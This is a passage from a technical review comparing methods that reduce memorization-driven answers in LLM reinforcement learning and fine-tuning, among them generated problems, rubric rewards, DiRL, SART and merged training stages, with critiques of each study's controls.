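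A second comparison is fairer on this point. It started with a model that had no previous reinforcement learning on reasoning. One copy trained on problems from the generators and another on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems. After the same number of steps, the copy trained on generated problems scored about two points higher on average. It did better on programming and logic, which DeepMath doesn't cover, and on two of the mathematics benchmarks. The two copies had similar AIME scores.

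DeepMath took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. The generators were cheaper but took a lot of manual work, because language models could not reliably write good ones.

### Changing the numbers

Developers can also vary the numbers in existing problems. *AdaR* (2025) gives a formal argument for this. It treats a problem as made up of a template, a set of numbers and a solution method. If each template always comes with the same numbers, a model can learn to associate those numbers with a stored solution. Choosing the numbers at random breaks this association.

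The memorized answer to the earlier problem about 2²⁴ was 7. If a program replaces the exponent 24 with each whole number from 1 to 50, the answer is 7 for only four of them (24, 30, 40 and 42), or 8%. In the two-route model, reasoning that succeeds 30% of the time would now earn more reward than recall.

The argument assumes that the same method works for any numbers. This assumption fails for some problems, such as the Putnam problem whose altered version led to a cubic equation. Changing the numbers also leaves the wording unchanged, and Shao and colleagues found that Qwen's habit of writing code depended on wording. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that new types of problem would help more than new numbers in old ones.

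### Rewarding the working as well as the answer

Another way to reduce the reward for recall is to require valid working as well as the right answer. Suppose that in the two-route model, recall gives the right answer on 90% of memorized problems but provides valid working for only a fifth of those answers. Requiring both would lower recall's success rate from 90% to 18%. Reasoning that reaches the right answer with valid working 30% of the time would then be rewarded more often than recall, even if the model had memorized every training problem.

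In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this against recall. They studied "miracle steps", in which a model makes no progress toward a solution and then states the correct answer without deriving it. To see whether the model already had access to these answers, they made it answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems where a correct answer followed other kinds of faulty working.

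The difference is consistent with recall, but the model could also have computed or estimated some answers without writing out the steps. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link to memorization is only a correlation.

The remedy replaces the outcome reward in reinforcement learning with a score from 0 to 10 for each solution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first writes a marking scheme for each problem, listing what a sound solution must establish. A smaller model, trained on Gemini's marks, then scores the solutions.

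Two copies of Qwen3-4B were trained for 200 steps on the same 9,000 problems, each with a different reward. The reward based on marking schemes cut miracle steps from 175 to 50. On AIME 2024, it raised the share of problems with at least one fully valid solution in 1,024 attempts from 26.7% to 62.6%. Some minor errors became more common, apparently because the model wrote longer solutions.

Gemini wrote the marking schemes, supplied the marks used to train the scoring model and judged the final solutions. A check by human experts found no sign that Gemini favored the new model's work. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the marking schemes from that of Gemini's skill as a teacher. Of the solutions with correct answers that the scoring model gave full marks, 17.6% contained faulty reasoning. All four tests were older public benchmarks.

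Rewarding the steps of a solution is a remedy for recalled answers, but probably not for recalled solutions such as the one Qwen produced for the 2²⁴ problem, because a recited proof can satisfy the marking scheme as well as an original one.

Zhang and colleagues didn't need a judge because the program that generated their problems could also check every step. Including the steps in the reward raised single-attempt accuracy by 4–5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were harder than those used in training. The model had no stored answers to these problems, so the gain shows that checking steps can help even when a model isn't relying on recall.

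### Rewarding answers that look like reasoning

Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization? Direction-Aware Diversity Exploration in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, try to detect recall from a model's internal activity. Their method, DiRL, uses a direction like Hong and colleagues', which runs from questions that need memory toward questions that need reasoning. It changes the reward in five steps:

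1. Before training, compute this direction, k, from the final-layer activity at the end of memory-heavy and reasoning-heavy prompts.
2. For each sampled answer, average the activity over its tokens and measure how far it points along k. If the value is positive, label the answer "reasoning-aligned". Otherwise label it "memorization-aligned".
3. Estimate how learning from each answer would change the model. For each token, this estimate depends on the difference between what the model wrote and the probabilities it had assigned. Tokens whose activity points toward reasoning count more.
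4. Compare each estimate with those of the other reasoning-aligned answers in the group, giving correct answers more weight. The less an answer resembles them, the higher its novelty score ν, which is scaled from 0 to 1 within each label.
5. Start with a reward r of +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. Change it to r + λν for a reasoning-aligned answer or r − λν for a memorization-aligned one, where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. GRPO then computes advantages as usual.

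This also addresses the practice claim, because a group whose answers are all correct can now produce a training signal. Suppose eight answers are all correct but only one is reasoning-aligned. That answer has no similar answers to be compared with, so it gets no bonus and keeps its reward of 1. If the other seven have novelty scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the reasoning-aligned answer gets an advantage of about +1.24, compared with zero under ordinary GRPO.

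The adjustment can also reward mistakes. When λ is 1.5, a wrong reasoning-aligned answer can earn +0.5 (−1 + 1.5), while a correct memorization-aligned one can earn −0.5 (1 − 1.5). Xia and colleagues give 1.5 as the default but list λ as 1.0 in their table of settings.

The experiments used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 7,500 MATH problems. The table gives single-attempt accuracy for the larger model. It also includes G²RL, an earlier method that rewards novel answers without using the direction k.

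| Test | GRPO | G²RL | DiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.4% | 79.3% | 83.0% |
| AMC | 53.0% | 54.1% | 61.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.3% | 17.0% | 19.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 10.4% | 15.6% | 18.3% |

On the AIME tests, G²RL achieved most of the improvement without the direction, and DiRL beat it by less than one problem out of 30. The direction seems to have helped more on AMC. Each training step took only 13–18% longer with DiRL than with GRPO.

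Xia and colleagues also tested the models on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in existing math problems. The larger DiRL model scored 93%, compared with 80% for G²RL. But they report no GRPO result on this test and no scores on the original problems, so we can't tell whether DiRL made the model less dependent on familiar numbers.

It is also unclear whether k measures recall. k separates two kinds of question, but the method depends on separating recalled answers from worked-out answers to the same question. A model reciting a leaked solution step by step might look reasoning-aligned. The share of reasoning-aligned answers on AIME 2025 was higher with DiRL (60%) than with G²RL (46%), but this is weak evidence because DiRL rewards that property directly.

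The direction k may also become invalid as the model changes. In Xia and colleagues' own runs, it turned by only 5 to 6 degrees. Nabi found a much larger turn in a different GRPO-trained model but did not test DiRL. Both results may be right, since the models and training differed.

### Giving shortcut examples less weight

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, look for shortcuts in the gradient, the change to the weights that each training example calls for. Their method, SART, is for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It requires a small validation set on which shortcuts don't work, and it computes two quantities for each training example:

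- A is the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and the average gradient on the validation set. A low value means that learning from the example would do little for the validation problems, or would make the model worse at them.
- R is the share of the example's gradient, measured by size, that comes from the final answer instead of the reasoning steps.

With the settings that Cao and colleagues used, the shortcut score is

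S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5),

and the example gets a weight of e^(−3S). An example with A = 0.5 and R = 0.4 scores zero and keeps its full weight. One with A = −0.1 and R = 0.8 scores 0.7, which reduces its weight to about 0.12.

SART then edits the gradients. If R is above 0.5, it halves the part of the gradient that comes from the answer. If A is below 0.3, it removes the part that lies along the validation gradient. This makes sense when A is negative, because that part would make the model worse at the validation problems. But when A is between 0 and 0.3, the formula as written removes a part that would help. SART also looks for the most harmful directions and keeps updates away from them.

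Cao and colleagues tested SART on a network with 3.2 million parameters and three artificial tasks. One task was to decide whether a + b is at least 10, but 70% of the training examples followed a shortcut based only on whether a was at least 5. On problems where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, ordinary SFT scored 3.2% and SART 95.8%. Across the three tasks, SFT averaged 19.4% and SART 87.9%, while the best of the other methods reached 54.6%. SART took about 2.5 times as long to train as ordinary SFT.

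These effects are large, but SART also used 500 validation examples that all followed the true rule. A fairer comparison would add those examples to the ordinary training set. A developer with enough problems known to be free of shortcuts could also train on them directly.

Cao and colleagues did not test SART with reinforcement learning, and it may well not detect recall there. A token that the model is already almost certain of contributes very little to the gradient, so a confidently recalled answer could have a low R. A recalled solution with full working would also spread its gradient over many steps. Finally, GRPO reverses the direction of the update for answers with negative advantages, so A would depend on the reward as well as on how the model reached the answer.

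### Teaching procedures earlier

If learning knowledge before reasoning causes the problem, one remedy is to teach reasoning earlier. Han and colleagues propose the most radical version, which begins training with rewards. *Procedural Pretraining* takes a milder approach and begins with text generated by simple algorithms. In models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, this text improved later learning even though it made up only 0.1–0.3% of the training data.

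This intervention requires few resources, but comparing it with standard pretraining can't separate the effect of the order from that of the extra data. Comparing it with pretraining that has the same procedural data mixed in evenly would isolate the effect of order. Another useful experiment would test whether the advantage lasts through reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues varied how they split compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning, keeping the estimated total equal. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. Runs with more mid-training did best on new problems of the same length, while runs that spent most of their compute on reinforcement learning did better on problems with 15 to 20 operations. On these longer problems, combining the stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

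Training on worked solutions first therefore didn't stop this model from learning from rewards. But the solutions covered many different problems, so the result doesn't show what would have happened if the model had memorized only a few solutions.

### Merging the stages

Song and colleagues go further by letting pretraining and reinforcement learning overlap. They extend the pretraining formula to reinforcement learning by treating the model's own correct answers as text to imitate and giving wrong answers a weight of zero. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 4, so a hard problem counts as much as an easy one as long as the model solves it at least once. A correct answer gets the same weight whether the model recalled it or reasoned it out, so merging the stages doesn't directly address the reward claim.

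A model with 124 million parameters was trained on 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of worked logic puzzles about who lives on which floor of a building. Reinforcement learning used puzzles that combined the same reasoning steps in new ways. In staged training, the model was trained on the general text first, then on the worked puzzles, and then with reinforcement learning. Merged training introduced the worked puzzles in the last part of pretraining and continued to include them during reinforcement learning.

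The best staged run solved 24.5% of new puzzles in one attempt and 73.5% within 16 attempts. The best merged runs were more accurate on these puzzles and on puzzles larger than those used in training. Merged training also raised coverage at the largest compute budgets.

The ranking was the opposite before reinforcement learning, when the staged model solved 87% of puzzles of the kinds shown in the worked examples and the merged model that had seen the most of them solved 52%. Kang and colleagues found the same kind of reversal after SFT. The effect of repeating the worked puzzles more often depended on the learning rate. Going through them four times instead of twice lowered the staged model's final accuracy from 24.5% to 15.2% at the higher of two learning rates, but raised it from 12.7% to 18.8% at the lower one.

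Song and colleagues also compared the methods at equal total compute, counting pretraining. Merged training had the highest accuracy at the smallest and largest budgets, and staged training did best at some budgets in between. On the larger puzzles, merged training did best at almost every budget. But Song and colleagues tried at least 25 merged combinations and only six staged ones, which gave merged training more chances to produce a high score.

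In a separate experiment, the models continued to train on some general pretraining text during reinforcement learning. They became better at predicting new general text in all eight comparisons, but their accuracy and coverage on the puzzles fell in most comparisons. Average scores on general benchmarks rose in seven of the eight, by less than 0.7 points.

This is weak evidence that general knowledge crowds out reasoning. The added text probably made up less than 1% of the tokens in each update. Each result also averages only two runs, so some of the declines may be chance. And the result concerns continued training on general text, not facts the model had already stored. It does suggest that preserving a small model's general abilities sometimes weakens a new skill.

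The advantage in accuracy was less clear with more realistic data. Song and colleagues trained 760-million-parameter models on mathematics problems while mixing in up to 5% of web text, code and worked reasoning. Accuracy on mathematics hardly changed, though the largest shares gave the best coverage. After further training on programming, all the merged models had higher accuracy than the staged one.

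### Moving facts out of the network

Deleting stored knowledge seems a poor way to free capacity for reasoning, since Merullo and colleagues' edit also weakened arithmetic. Moving knowledge to a separate store does less harm. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues' database did not clearly harm general language ability, and Cheng, Tian and colleagues' lookup table improved reasoning. However, the model then depends on the store, and it must still retain enough knowledge to recognize which facts are relevant.

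### Equal compute and fresh problems

Two of the remedies for the order claim were tested with equal compute and newly generated problems. These are the best-controlled tests, but both used very small models. The evidence on larger models is less well controlled.

| Remedy | Equal compute? | Fresh problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Generated problems (Zeng and colleagues) | Used less than a third as much as continued training; same number of steps as DeepMath | Yes, 50 new types, plus public benchmarks |
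| Marking schemes (Mang and colleagues) | Same number of steps, plus the cost of the marking | No |
| DiRL (Xia and colleagues) | No, 13–18% more time per step | Changed numbers, but without a GRPO comparison |
| SART (Cao and colleagues) | No, about 2.5 times the cost | Yes, artificial tasks |
| Mid-training before rewards (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, generated problems |
| Merged stages (Song and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, generated puzzles |
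| Lookup table (Cheng, Tian and colleagues) | Same total size and same number of parameters used per token | No, public benchmarks |
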